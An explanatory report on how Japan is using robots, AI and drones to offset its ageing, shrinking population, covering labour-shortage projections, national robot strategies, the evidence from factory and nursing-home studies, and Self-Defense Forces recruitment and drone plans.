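# Japan's use of robots and AI to offset an ageing, shrinking population

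## Why is Japan turning to robots and AI, and what has it planned?

Japan has the oldest population of any large country, and its working-age population has been shrinking since the mid-1990s. Successive governments have planned for machines to do more of the work. They started with robots for factories, care homes and building sites, then in 2016 broadened the plans into a scheme for a whole society run on sensor data and AI. In 2026 the government set a target of about 10 million AI robots by 2040. These robots use AI to handle varied tasks, whereas older industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer has programmed. The government wants to use them in defence, among other fields, because the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's armed forces, also recruit from the shrinking population of young people.

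### The population

Japan's population was 122,972,528 in the October 2025 census, 3.2 million lower than in 2020, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026). Tokyo was the only one of the 47 prefectures to gain residents. People aged 65 and over made up a record 29.4% of the population, according to Xinhua's *Japan's population falls 2.5 pct from 2020 to 2025* (2026).

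The working-age population, everyone aged 15 to 64 whether or not they work, matters more for the economy. It peaked at about 87 million in 1995. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's official monthly estimates, *人口推計* (2025), put it at 73.58 million on 1 July 2025.

| | Total population | Aged 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 128.1 million (2008) | 87.3 million (1995) |
| 2025 | 123.0 million | 73.6 million |
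| 2040, projected | 112.8 million | 62.1 million |
| 2070, projected | 87.0 million | 45.4 million |

The projected figures are the medium variant that the National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, a government body, published in April 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Faces Shortage of 11 Million Workers by 2040* reported at the time that the institute expected a tenth of the population to be foreign by 2070.

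Fertility is already lower than the institute assumed, and migration is higher. The institute assumed that fertility would settle near 1.36 children per woman, but the rate was 1.15 in 2024 (a population without migration needs about 2.1 to hold steady). It also assumed a net inflow of roughly 164,000 foreigners a year, but the Statistics Bureau of Japan recorded a rise of 329,000 in the foreign population in the year to July 2025. The second error matters far more for the size of the working-age population in 2040. Almost everyone in that group has already been born, so migration can still change its size but births can't change it much.

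The working-age population is also shrinking more slowly now than it will later. In the year to July 2025 it fell by only 200,000, or 0.27%. To reach 62.1 million by 2040, it would have to fall by about 1.1% a year on average. Much of that drop comes in the late 2030s, when the large generation born in the early 1970s turns 65. Meanwhile, the number of people aged 75 and over, who need the most care, grew by 533,000 in one year.

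### Eleven million missing workers, or none

Discussions of Japanese automation often start with a projected shortage of 11 million workers by 2040. The Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of the staffing company Recruit, produced the figure with a labour-market model, which its *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan* describes in some detail. The figure became widely known in March 2023 through reports such as The Japan Times (2023), and people have since often quoted it as though it were a demographic fact.

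To project demand for workers, the institute used data from before 2019 to estimate how employment in each industry changes with output, wages and working hours, then applied those relationships to a future economy with little growth. To project supply, it predicted what share of each sex and age group would be in the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) and multiplied those shares by the official population projection. It expected the share of married women aged 30 to 34 in the labour force to rise from 71.5% in 2021 to 83.5% in 2040. The last part of the model uses the ratio of job openings to applicants to adjust unemployment and wages, which in turn affect both supply and demand.

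The model projects demand for 68.7 million workers in 2040 and a supply of 57.7 million. Demand stays close to today's level because the elderly population keeps growing until about 2042, and older people depend on labour-intensive services. The institute expects about a quarter of jobs for carers and for drivers to go unfilled, and 22% of those in construction, compared with 6.8% for clerical staff, technicians and specialists.

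Recruit Works Institute's estimate of labour supply now looks too low. The institute used the 2017 population projection, which put the working-age population at 71.7 million in 2025, almost 2 million below the actual number, and at 59.8 million in 2040, compared with 62.1 million in the 2023 projection. But it also notes that faster economic growth would raise demand for workers and widen the gap. In a companion summary in Japanese, the institute argued that thorough automation, together with small jobs for older people, paid or rewarded side activities and the removal of wasteful work, could delay the start of the shortage until 2032.

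The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs the current robot strategy, expects no large overall shortage at all. Its revised estimate of employment in 2040, METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026), has the number of people in work falling from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million, with demand falling to match. What METI foresees is a mismatch:

| Type of worker, 2040 | Demand | Supply | Balance |
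|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who put AI and robots to use | 7.82 million | 4.43 million | 3.39 million short |
| Clerical staff | 10.39 million | 14.76 million | 4.37 million surplus |
| Frontline workers (production, construction, services) | 32.83 million | 30.23 million | 2.60 million short |

METI includes mechanical engineers and several kinds of IT engineer in the first category, so the shortage extends beyond AI researchers. The mismatch is also geographic, with a surplus of 1.93 million workers in greater Tokyo, most of them clerical, and shortages in Hokkaido, the north-east and Kyushu. METI's first version, which China Daily (2025) reported in May 2025, put the clerical surplus at 2.14 million, less than half the present figure. If generative AI and robots advance faster than METI's main case assumes, it thinks demand for clerical workers could drop further, to 6.8 million.

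The METI and Recruit Works forecasts for the same year differ by 11 million people. About half of the difference comes from supply. METI expects 5.4 million more people to be working than Recruit Works does. It starts from a different survey with a somewhat higher count, and uses newer projections of population and labour participation. The other half comes from demand, but AI and robots explain only part of this half. METI estimates that AI, robots and better skills will together save the equivalent of about 2 million workers.

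METI's result also depends on policy going well. A later METI presentation, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), assumes that domestic investment grows by 4% a year to 200 trillion yen in fiscal 2040 and that the economy grows by 1.7% a year in real terms. Without an active industrial policy, METI expects growth of 0.1%. Because the estimate assumes that firms invest heavily and adopt AI and robots, it is not evidence that they will. Past forecasts are also a reason for some caution, because Japan's labour force has so far grown while its population fell, as more women and older people took jobs.

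### Machines and immigrants

For decades, Japanese governments declined to bring in foreign workers on a large scale. *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*, an IEEE Robotics and Automation Society overview of national robot plans, links Japan's investment in robots to its historically tight immigration rules and, more tentatively, to a preference for preserving traditional values. When Shinzo Abe's government created a visa in 2019 for foreign workers in short-staffed trades, he insisted that it was not an immigration policy. Robots did not raise the same political problem, and Japan already made and exported more industrial robots than any other country.

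The government is now pursuing immigration as well as automation, and official projections already include a good deal of immigration. The number of foreign residents reached 3.84 million in the 2025 census, or 3.1% of the population, up 40% in five years. According to a newspaper report cited by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the government aims to take in 1.23 million workers under its labour migration programmes. However, foreign workers may not come in the numbers Japan wants. The Japan Times (2024) reported an estimate by the research arm of the Japan International Cooperation Agency, the state aid agency, that 5.91 million foreigners would be working in Japan in 2040 at the current pace, almost 1 million fewer than the government's growth target requires. That gap had more than doubled since the agency's 2022 estimate, after the researchers accounted for slower-than-expected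 growth in countries such as Vietnam and Myanmar.

### Society 5.0

In January 2016 the cabinet adopted its fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, one of a series of five-year research plans, and with it the name Society 5.0. The number continues a count of historical stages: hunting, farming, industry and information come first. In the information society, people look up data and decide what to do with it. In Society 5.0, as the government defines it, much of that work passes to machines, in a loop of four steps:

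1. Sensors in the physical world collect data.
2. Networks carry the data to computers that store and combine them.
3. AI analyses the combined data.
4. The results go back into the physical world, as advice to a person or as an instruction to a machine.

The government gives farming as one example. Drones and field sensors record crop growth and soil moisture, and this data is combined with weather forecasts and river levels. AI then works out when each field needs water or harvesting. Automatic gates let in the water and a driverless tractor does the fieldwork, so one farmer can look after land that used to need several.

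The phrase covers far more than robots, and at first it was as much a slogan for economic growth as a labour policy. The ageing, shrinking population has since shifted its focus towards saving labour. According to the EU-Japan Centre's *Robotics*, an industry overview, the shrinking workforce and the pandemic have sped up the policy's implementation and driven rapid growth in service robots for hospitality, transport and housework. Parliament passed a law in 2020 that lets designated "super cities", currently Osaka and Tsukuba, set aside some rules that keep AI-driven robots out of public places.

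Ten years on, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society still treats Society 5.0 as the overall direction of Japan's basic plans. The cabinet adopted the seventh plan, for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, on 27 March 2026. The IEEE society highlights the new plan's shift in emphasis towards military technology. The plan gives priority to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and calls for more domestic research on drones and other unmanned vehicles.

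### The robot strategies of 2015 and 2026

Japan's first national plan devoted to robots, the New Robot Strategy of February 2015, came a year before Society 5.0. The Abe government wanted the yearly market for robots to grow by 2020 in two areas. It was to double in manufacturing, from 600 billion to 1.2 trillion yen, and grow twentyfold in services and other fields, from 60 billion to 1.2 trillion yen. The second target was the one relevant to the labour shortage because it covered care, farming, construction and logistics.

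Japan appears to have missed both targets. In slides for an expert panel, *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), METI put the 2022 world market for industrial robots at 0.8 trillion yen, with a Japanese share of 65.9%, and the market for service robots, including drones, at 2.8 trillion yen, with a Japanese share of 11.7%. These figures imply Japanese sales of around 0.5 trillion and 0.3 trillion yen, two years after the deadline. The comparison is rough because the 2015 targets used different definitions, and broader industry statistics give a higher figure for industrial robots. But the shortfall in service robots is too large for definitions to explain. American and Chinese firms each held about a third of the service robot market.

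METI began work on a successor in January 2026, and ministries adopted the AI Robotics Strategy on 26 March. It covers physical AI, which senses and acts in the physical world, for example through robots or vehicles. The goals in the original summary, the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略*, did not include a number of robots. At the end of April, METI's *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026) listed 16 fields. The version that METI released on 30 June, the Cabinet Secretariat's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), lists 18 fields and gives a figure of about 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040, which would be one for every six people of working age.

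The 18 fields are:

- **Making and building:** small-batch manufacturing of varied products, shipbuilding, civil engineering, building construction and infrastructure maintenance.
- **Services:** logistics, retail, hotels, restaurants and food manufacturing, medical care, nursing care, private security and waste disposal.
- **Land:** agriculture and forestry.
- **The state:** disaster response, policing and defence.

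Restaurants and food manufacturing, which count as one field, and medical care were the additions of June.

The government also wants Japanese companies to hold more than 30% of the world market, as a third force beside the United States and China. It expects that market to be worth 60 trillion yen in 2040 and wants 20 trillion of it. The 60 trillion figure matches a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that METI used in January, which covers "multi-purpose" robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. Most of the growth in that forecast comes after about 2030, so the market is still very small.

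Under earlier policy, officials funded development and trials first and encouraged adoption afterwards. Under the new strategy, they want robots in workplaces early, because working robots produce data that improve the AI models, and better, cheaper robots then attract more buyers. The first wave is limited to eight fairly simple tasks, including inspection, carrying goods, cleaning, loading pallets and welding. Work that needs deft fingers is planned for about 2030 or later. The accompanying list of measures, the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, includes support for buyers and for mass production, a safety certification system, and a central hub where developers can test robots in replicas of factories and disaster sites. Public bodies in disaster response, construction and defence are to be steady early customers. A draft that the Yomiuri newspaper saw in March aimed for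 practical use in every field by 2030, according to Dawn's *Japan to set up global hubs for AI robotics research* (2026).

### Noetra and the domestic model

The largest identified sum of public money in the strategy goes to software. On 30 June the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced that Noetra, a new company, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute, would lead the development of a Japanese multimodal foundation model. This is a large AI model, trained on several kinds of data such as text, images and video, that other developers can adapt to their own robots. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), Noetra builds and supplies the model, while AIST does supporting research with institutes in the United States, Canada, France and Britain. Akazawa argued for a national model on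 the grounds that Japan has unusually large amounts of data from elderly care, factories, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* reported that the four companies each took more than 10% of the venture at its founding. It now has 44 investors. The state is to provide 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) this fiscal year and about 1 trillion yen over five years, according to Asia Times, but AFP's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* noted that the full amount depends on results. A first model could appear as early as this fiscal year, followed by an improved one each year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*.

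The company's own timetable for robots is slower. Noetra plans to start with a language and reasoning model, add images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and work towards a model that understands space and physical properties around fiscal 2030. That leaves ten years for such a model to help put 10 million robots to work. Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia processors in a facility due to open in June 2028. The project will therefore depend on American chips, although it is meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI or other makers of general-purpose models.

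### AI as national strength

Two weeks after the robot announcement, the government set out its wider reasoning in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The first plan was only half a year old, but the government judged that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, had changed the situation. It wrote that how a country uses them has become "a matter directly linked to national strength", in which it included economic power, defence capabilities and technology. The plan lists population decline first among the long-standing problems that AI should help to solve, ahead of weak domestic investment and stagnant wages.

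The Cabinet Office is focusing on physical AI and on "vertical AI", systems built for one industry from that industry's own data. It cites projections that public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 will reach 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI, 23.1 trillion for vertical AI and 68 trillion for semiconductors. Faster adoption of AI is expected to add a comparatively modest 0.2 percentage points to the yearly growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The government also concedes that Japan is behind, and that its gap with other growing countries widened in 2025 in both AI use and private AI investment.

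## Have robots and AI made up for missing workers so far?

So far, people have filled the gap much more than machines have. An average of 68.28 million people had jobs in 2025, 4.52 million more than a decade earlier, according to the Japan Economic Foundation's *Number of Employed Increases for 5th Year*. The working-age population shrank over that decade, and the foundation attributes the rise in employment to more women and older people working. Robots have helped in narrower ways. Studies suggest that they raised output and wages in factories and helped nursing homes keep staff, but that they also increased the number of jobs in both settings.

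### Women, older people and foreigners

Women account for nearly all of the latest rise in employment. The Japan International Labour Foundation (JILAF, 2026) put the number of employed women at a record 31.26 million in 2025, up 440,000 from the year before, while total employment grew by just under 500,000.

Few people aged 25 to 54 are left to recruit. The share of this age group in the labour force rose from 88.5% in 2021 to 90.3% in 2025, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026), OECD figures republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The number in the labour force still fell by 840,000, to 41.08 million, in the matching FRED series, because the age group is shrinking by almost half a million people a year. Without the rise in participation, the fall would have been about twice as large. At today's population, each further percentage point would add about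 455,000 workers. Even if participation reached 95%, Japan would gain only about 2 million, while the official projection is for the working-age population to fall by 11.5 million by 2040.

Japan can draw more on older workers for a while. The number of people aged 55 to 64 in the labour force grew by 1.25 million between 2021 and 2025, to 13.33 million, according to FRED. The large generation born in the early 1970s starts to enter this age group in 2026, which should help keep it large until the late 2030s. After that, the size of the workforce will depend on how many of them keep working past 65.

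The number of women aged 15 to 64 in the labour force, who overlap with both of these age groups, rose by 910,000 over the same four years in the FRED figures. Further gains from women may come more from longer hours than from more women joining the labour force. Employment reached a then-record 67.8 million in 2024, but hours worked did not rise significantly, according to Nippon.com's *Seniors and Women Boost Japan’s Labor Force to Record High*. The number of people in work therefore overstates how much of the gap they have filled.

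Foreign workers are the only source of labour that could still grow a lot. The number of foreign residents rose by about 1.1 million between the 2020 and 2025 censuses, though some of them are children or students. Most new arrivals are probably of working age, so without them the working-age population would have fallen more than twice as fast in the year to July 2025. The limit is how many people want to come, and researchers at the state aid agency expect too few.

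The new jobs are mostly in services. According to JILAF, employment in medical and welfare services rose by 250,000 in 2025 to 9.47 million, while manufacturing employment fell by 130,000 to 10.33 million. If this continues, medical and welfare services will soon employ more people than manufacturing. Japan has used robots in factories for decades but has much less experience using them in care.

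### Factory robots and jobs, 1978 to 2017

It is hard to tell whether factory robots create or destroy jobs, because companies tend to buy robots when business is good, which is also when they hire. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) addressed this problem in *Robots and Employment* by looking at the price of robots. If better technology makes robots cheaper, and employment then changes in the industries that benefit most, strong sales are less likely to explain the change.

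They used surveys in which Japanese robot makers reported how many robots they had shipped from 1978 to 2017, for how much money, to which industries and for which tasks. Dividing value by quantity gave a price for each type of robot. Welding robots became steadily cheaper, helped by numerical control and by electric motors that replaced hydraulics. Assembly robots fell in price by less. In 1982 welding robots made up 46% of robot spending by makers of transport machinery, which includes cars, but only 3% in electrical machinery, where assembly robots made up 76%. The economists gave each industry its own price index:

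ln(robot price for an industry) = sum over robot types of [initial share of the industry's robot spending × ln(price of that type)]

If the price of welding robots halved and nothing else changed, this index would fall by more than a quarter for transport machinery and by about 2% for electrical machinery. The shares stay fixed at their starting values, so an industry can't lower its index by changing what it buys.

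Adachi and colleagues then compared 13 industries at five-year intervals. They allowed for lasting differences between industries, for changes that affected all industries in a given year, and for trade, offshoring, the make-up of the workforce and investment in other technology. A 1% fall in the robot price led to 1.54% more robots and 0.44% more employment. A large buyer such as the car industry could itself affect robot prices, so they recalculated the prices without each industry's own purchases, then again using only export prices. The employment effect stayed between 0.4% and 0.5%, though 13 industries is a small sample.

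In their model, cheaper robots affect employment in two opposing ways. Robots take over tasks from workers, which reduces employment, but they also cut production costs, so companies can lower prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that robots can't do. Employment rises overall if customers respond strongly enough to the lower prices. The evidence mostly fits this model. A 1% fall in robot prices raised an industry's real output by about 0.6% and cut its output prices by about 0.26%, although the price result disappears when electrical machinery, for which the price data are poor, is included. In an earlier column for RIETI, a government-affiliated economic research institute, the same economists credited growing exports, but their later paper finds no effect on exports, and the extra sales were within Japan.

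They also compared local labour markets, which makes the results easier to set beside foreign research. One more robot per 1,000 workers had these effects:

| Outcome in the local area | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of people employed | +1.9% |
| Population | +1.8% |
| Share of the population in work | no clear change |
| Hours per worker | −1.9% |
| Hourly wage | +4.0% |

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, using a similar method, had found that robots reduced employment in the United States by about 1.6%. The Japanese result is much better for workers, but it is weaker evidence about a national labour shortage than it first appears. Population rose along with employment, so robots seem to have attracted or kept workers who would otherwise have lived elsewhere in Japan. If so, part of the employment gained in one region was lost in others. The rise in employment and the fall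 in hours per worker also roughly cancel out, so total hours worked hardly changed. Robots let factories produce more in those hours, which is what a country running out of workers needs.

Factory robots can't explain how Japan has coped with a shrinking working-age population since the mid-1990s. The number of robots per worker rose rapidly in the 1980s, then levelled off or fell from the 1990s, just as that population began to shrink. Adachi and colleagues attribute the decline to companies not replacing old robots and to manufacturing itself shrinking. Robots also stayed concentrated in a few industries. As late as 2017, makers of electrical and transport machinery bought 68% of the robots sold within Japan.

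### Robots in nursing homes

Care is a harder test for robots because workers do varied, physical tasks with frail people, and must do them where those people live. Officials project a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The most direct evidence on whether robots help comes from *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a study of 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. All were non-profit, and 26% used at least one robot. The industry ministry defines a robot broadly, as a device that senses something, makes a decision and acts on it, so a bed sensor that alerts staff can count.

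Nursing homes that buy robots are larger, have slightly frailer residents and more often employ a personnel manager than homes that don't. To separate the effect of the robots from these differences, the researchers used regional differences in subsidies. From 2015 the central government gave each prefecture money to improve elderly care, and some prefectures spent part of it on robots, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. By 2017 the number of robots a prefecture planned to subsidise ranged from none to more than one per nursing home. One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home used robots by about 43 percentage points.

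The researchers then looked only at the part of robot use that could be predicted from these plans. This works if the plans affected staffing only through robots. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar ageing and labour shortages, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

| Homes with robots, compared with homes without | Simple comparison | Using the subsidies |
|---|---|---|
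| Care workers | no clear difference | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more | 26% more |
| Regular staff only | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Managers who call retention a problem | no clear difference | 26 percentage points fewer |

All of the extra staff were non-regular, meaning part-time or on contracts with fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12. Because the survey did not cover hours, Eggleston and colleagues can't say whether residents received more hours of care. A home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would count as having more staff. In a simple comparison, pay was almost identical in homes with and without robots. Robots had no measurable effect on revenue, which is unsurprising because the state sets fees and most homes are nearly full.

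The estimate that robots increased care staff by 28% is hard to accept as it stands. That is a large effect for devices that attracted a subsidy of at most 100,000 yen each, and it is more than six times the estimate from the simple comparison. The researchers suggest that homes with trouble hiring are more likely to adopt robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but the finding that robots increased staffing seems more reliable than the 28% figure.

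A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), gives smaller numbers. The researchers ran their own surveys of homes in 2020 and 2022 to track how staffing and tasks changed as homes added robots. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they report that homes with 10% more robots had about 0.3% more caregivers. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. Robot use was also associated with fewer staff leaving their jobs.

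In this study, homes that added robots, especially monitoring robots, also used restraints less and had fewer cases of bedsores. Robots took on a larger share of tasks such as moving residents, and care workers spent more of their effort on what the researchers call "human touch" work. However, homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move around or bathe, had more falls. These are correlations, and the improvements may be because better-run homes buy more robots.

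Even if both studies are right, the gain for Japan as a whole is uncertain. Care homes compete for the same workers, so a home that keeps its staff may leave another short. Robots reduce the national shortage only if they keep people in care work who would otherwise leave, attract new people to it, or let each worker look after more residents. Lower turnover suggests that robots keep people in care work, but neither study measures this for the whole sector.

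### Wright's care home

The anthropologist James Wright came to a much gloomier conclusion. He spent seven months at a public care home in Kanagawa, south of Tokyo, which he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. The home tried three robots, for about six weeks each:

- **Hug**, which lifts a person, for example from a bed to a wheelchair.
- **Paro**, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound.
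- **Pepper**, a child-sized humanoid that led exercises and games.

In his article on the fieldwork, Wright concludes that the robots gave carers more tasks, made part of their work less skilled and raised costs. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes him as saying that staff had to move the robots, clean them, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them while they ran and put them away afterwards. This work took up time that carers would have spent talking to residents.

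The carers rejected Hug, the lifting robot, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, Wright told Danely in *Relatives and Robots*. Although more than 80% of the carers had back pain and they were still lifting residents by hand, they wanted to provide care with their own hands. One said that the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Some residents enjoyed the robots, especially Paro. But the manager decided that none of the three saved enough work, according to Allison's review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, and the home did not adopt them.

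One home is a small sample, and a six-week trial gives staff little time to get used to a machine. But Wright also interviewed people at robot companies, and managers and staff at several other homes that had bought care robots. He found substantial evidence that most use stopped within a few months. Adoption figures that count ownership may therefore overstate use, because a home may still own a robot it no longer uses.

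Wright also thinks robots could make it easier to employ migrants. If a robot leads the songs and exercises, a carer needs less Japanese and less knowledge of Japanese culture. He worries that homes would then treat care as cheaper, lower-status work. Eggleston and colleagues found that homes with robots were more likely to employ foreigners, but the link disappeared when they used the subsidies to isolate the robots' effect.

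### Sensors, lifts and companions

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers mostly studied different machines. Wright watched a lifting robot and two companion robots. In the 2017 survey the most common type was the monitoring robot, which alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help:

| Type of robot | Share of nursing homes using it, 2017 |
|---|---|
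| Monitoring | 14.9% |
| Lifting and transfer | 7.7% |
| Mobility, toileting and bathing | 5.3% |
| Communication and companionship | 2.8% |

A monitoring sensor by the bed works while staff are elsewhere. It can save them a walk down the corridor at night, and it doesn't interfere with contact between carers and residents. A lifting robot adds steps to every lift because someone has to fetch and position it. A companion robot often needs a carer beside it, at least with residents who have dementia. In keeping with this pattern, Sakura's staff adopted tablets for record-keeping and later robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

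The benefits of sensors are still modest. In a government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the devices reduced their mental burden, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Managers were more positive when the researchers polled more than 700 of them in January 2020: 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve stress, and more than 85% agreed that lifting robots reduce physical strain. Lifting robots probably protect carers' backs when carers use them. But the carers Wright studied objected to the robot's effect on their relationship with the resident, which a question about strain would not measure.

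Wright looked at how much work each robot created, while the economists mainly counted staff. A home might have more staff because its robots need looking after, so the higher numbers alone don't show that robots save labour. The better retention is stronger evidence that robots make the job easier.

### How much is in use now

Care robots have spread since 2016, when 17.6% of nursing homes had one, and Eggleston and colleagues now describe them as relatively common. Adoption was lower across elderly care as a whole. Allison cites a 2019 study of more than 9,000 care facilities in which only about 10% had introduced any robot, and Wright suspects that fewer were actually using them.

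Most of these machines do a single job, unlike the AI robots in the government's 2040 target. Even the sensors that work best in nursing homes need a person to answer the alarm.

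## Can drones and automation replace the soldiers Japan cannot recruit?

Drones and automation can replace some of the people the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) cannot recruit, mainly on ships, around bases and on long patrols. So far, they appear to replace far fewer people than the SDF expects to lose, and drones themselves need skilled staff. In March 2025 the SDF had 220,252 people for 247,154 posts. The Ministry of Defense now plans to buy tens of thousands of drones and cut 10,000 posts from the ground force.

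### The empty posts

The SDF's authorised strength is the number of uniformed posts it may fill, and its staffing rate is the percentage of those posts that are filled. *The personnel base of the Japan Self-Defense Forces*, by Tomohiro Sato, breaks down the March 2025 figures by rank. Sato is an F-15 pilot in the Japanese air force who spent a year at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

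| | Posts | People serving | Empty posts | Staffing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 46,788 | 43,434 | 3,354 | 92.8% |
| Warrant officers | 4,883 | 4,699 | 184 | 96.2% |
| Upper enlisted ranks (such as sergeants) | 141,848 | 139,572 | 2,276 | 98.4% |
| Lowest ranks | 53,635 | 32,547 | 21,088 | 60.7% |
| Total | 247,154 | 220,252 | 26,902 | 89.1% |

Almost four in five of the empty posts are in the lowest ranks, where 80.7% of posts were still filled four years earlier. The shortage will probably reach higher ranks later, because many privates go on to become sergeants.

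Newer figures are slightly worse. Defence sources put the number serving at about 218,000, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). The ground force had the lowest staffing rate of the three branches in 2025, at 87.7%, and its rate fell to 86.5% a year later. Reservists can't fill the gap, because fewer than half of the posts in the most readily available reserve are filled.

### Why fewer people join

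Applications to the SDF fell from 105,984 in fiscal 2014 to 61,742 in fiscal 2024, and the number of recruits fell from 14,187 to 9,724, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Challenges in Reinforcing the Human Resource Base of the SDF* (2026). The whole decline came from the two entry routes aimed mainly at high-school leavers, while recruitment through the other routes, such as officer training, rose slightly.

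The falling number of young people explains only part of this. The population aged 18 to 26 shrank by 41% between 1994 and 2024, but applications fell by about the same percentage in just ten years. In 2018 the ministry raised the maximum age for recruits from 26 to 32, which made the pool of eligible people about as large as it had been in 1994.

Competition for high-school leavers probably matters more for the recent fall. About 59% of young people now go to university, and the number of job openings for each high-school leaver looking for work rose from 1.28 in 2014 to 3.70 in 2024.

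Working conditions also put people off. Sato lists long hours, a poor working environment and a lack of personal growth among the common reasons for resigning. The SDF also moves people around the country, often to rural bases, while young Japanese increasingly want stable, local jobs. Resignations before the end of a normal career reached about 6,260 in fiscal 2023. Around half of those who resign leave within their first five years.

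Better pay seems to be helping. A 20-year-old private now earns about 4.5 million yen a year before allowances, up from 3.3 million three years earlier, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Defense of Japan 2026* (2026). In fiscal 2025 about 11,000 people joined, still well short of the planned 15,000, and resignations fell by about 1,000 to 4,600. One good year can't show how much of the improvement came from pay.

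### The ministry's projection to 2045

In February 2026 the ministry projected that the SDF would shrink from about 220,000 people to 180,000 in 2035 and 130,000 in 2045. It calls the projection mechanical. Each year it adds the people who join and subtracts those who leave:

- **New recruits:** the fiscal 2024 number, reduced in line with the population aged 18 to 32.
- **Rehired staff:** the fiscal 2024 number every year.
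- **Retirements at the age limit:** an estimate from the current make-up of the force up to 2035, then the 2035 number every year.
- **Resignations:** the fiscal 2024 number, reduced in line with the same population.
- **People finishing fixed-term contracts:** the expected number reaching the end of a contract, multiplied by the share who left in recent years.

The population aged 18 to 32 falls by 26% over the period, from 17.3 million to 12.8 million, but the SDF shrinks by 41%. The SDF already loses more people each year than it gains, so on these assumptions it would shrink even if the number of young people stayed the same.

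The ministry's projection left out the effects of better pay and of changes in the economy. The omission of pay already matters, because the SDF gained about 1,300 more recruits in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024 and lost about 1,000 fewer people to resignation. If both improvements lasted, they could total roughly 20,000 people by 2035, half of the projected loss. The true gain would be smaller, because some of the extra recruits would also leave.

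The method also makes the later years look worse, because the ministry ties resignations to the number of young people rather than to the size of the SDF. This raises the implied resignation rate from about 2.6% a year to 3.2%. On the other hand, the ministry assumes young people will keep joining at the 2024 rate, although that rate had been falling. The 2045 figure is therefore more a warning about current trends than a forecast. It also covers only how many people the SDF would have, not how many it would need if machines did more of the work.

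### From the 2022 strategy to 52,000 drones

The government made unmanned systems (aircraft, vehicles, boats and submersibles with no one on board) one of seven priorities in its National Defense Strategy of December 2022. According to The Japan Times (2024), the government said in the strategy that these systems are often cheaper than crewed ones, reduce casualties and can operate for long periods. The Diplomat (2023) reports that it also expected them to give Japan an asymmetric advantage in a war, and wanted practical results soon, especially underwater. Replacing missing recruits was not the main argument at the time.

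The accompanying five-year plan, the Ministry of Defense's *Defense Buildup Program* (2022), did address the labour shortage. The ministry saw "no prospect of an increase in the number of recruits" and called for automation, frigates with smaller crews and base security that needed fewer people. It set aside about 1 trillion yen for unmanned systems. It also decided to phase out the ground force's attack and observation helicopters and pass most of their work to drones.

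In 2022 the government considered raising the total number of posts, but Sato explains that it chose to fill the existing ones first. It kept the total at about 247,000 and moved about 2,000 posts from the ground force to the navy and air force. It also gave the SDF more to do. Cyber units alone were to grow to about 4,000 people by fiscal 2027, so some of any labour saved was already committed to new tasks.

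By March 2026 population decline had become a central argument for drones. The Ministry of Defense's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026) describes an "urgent need" for unmanned systems as the population falls. The ministry's main project is a coastal defence system called SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), which it wants in place in fiscal 2027. The fiscal 2026 budget provides 100.1 billion yen for SHIELD and other unmanned systems.

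SHIELD combines ten types of cheap drone, which would attack an invading force at successive distances from the shore:

1. Long-range drones from the air force, the ground force and navy ships find and strike warships far out at sea.
2. Smaller drones circle over the waters around remote islands and hit landing boats, while unmanned boats and submersibles watch the coast.
3. Drones small enough for a soldier to carry attack vehicles that get ashore.

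Another type protects radar stations from enemy drones.

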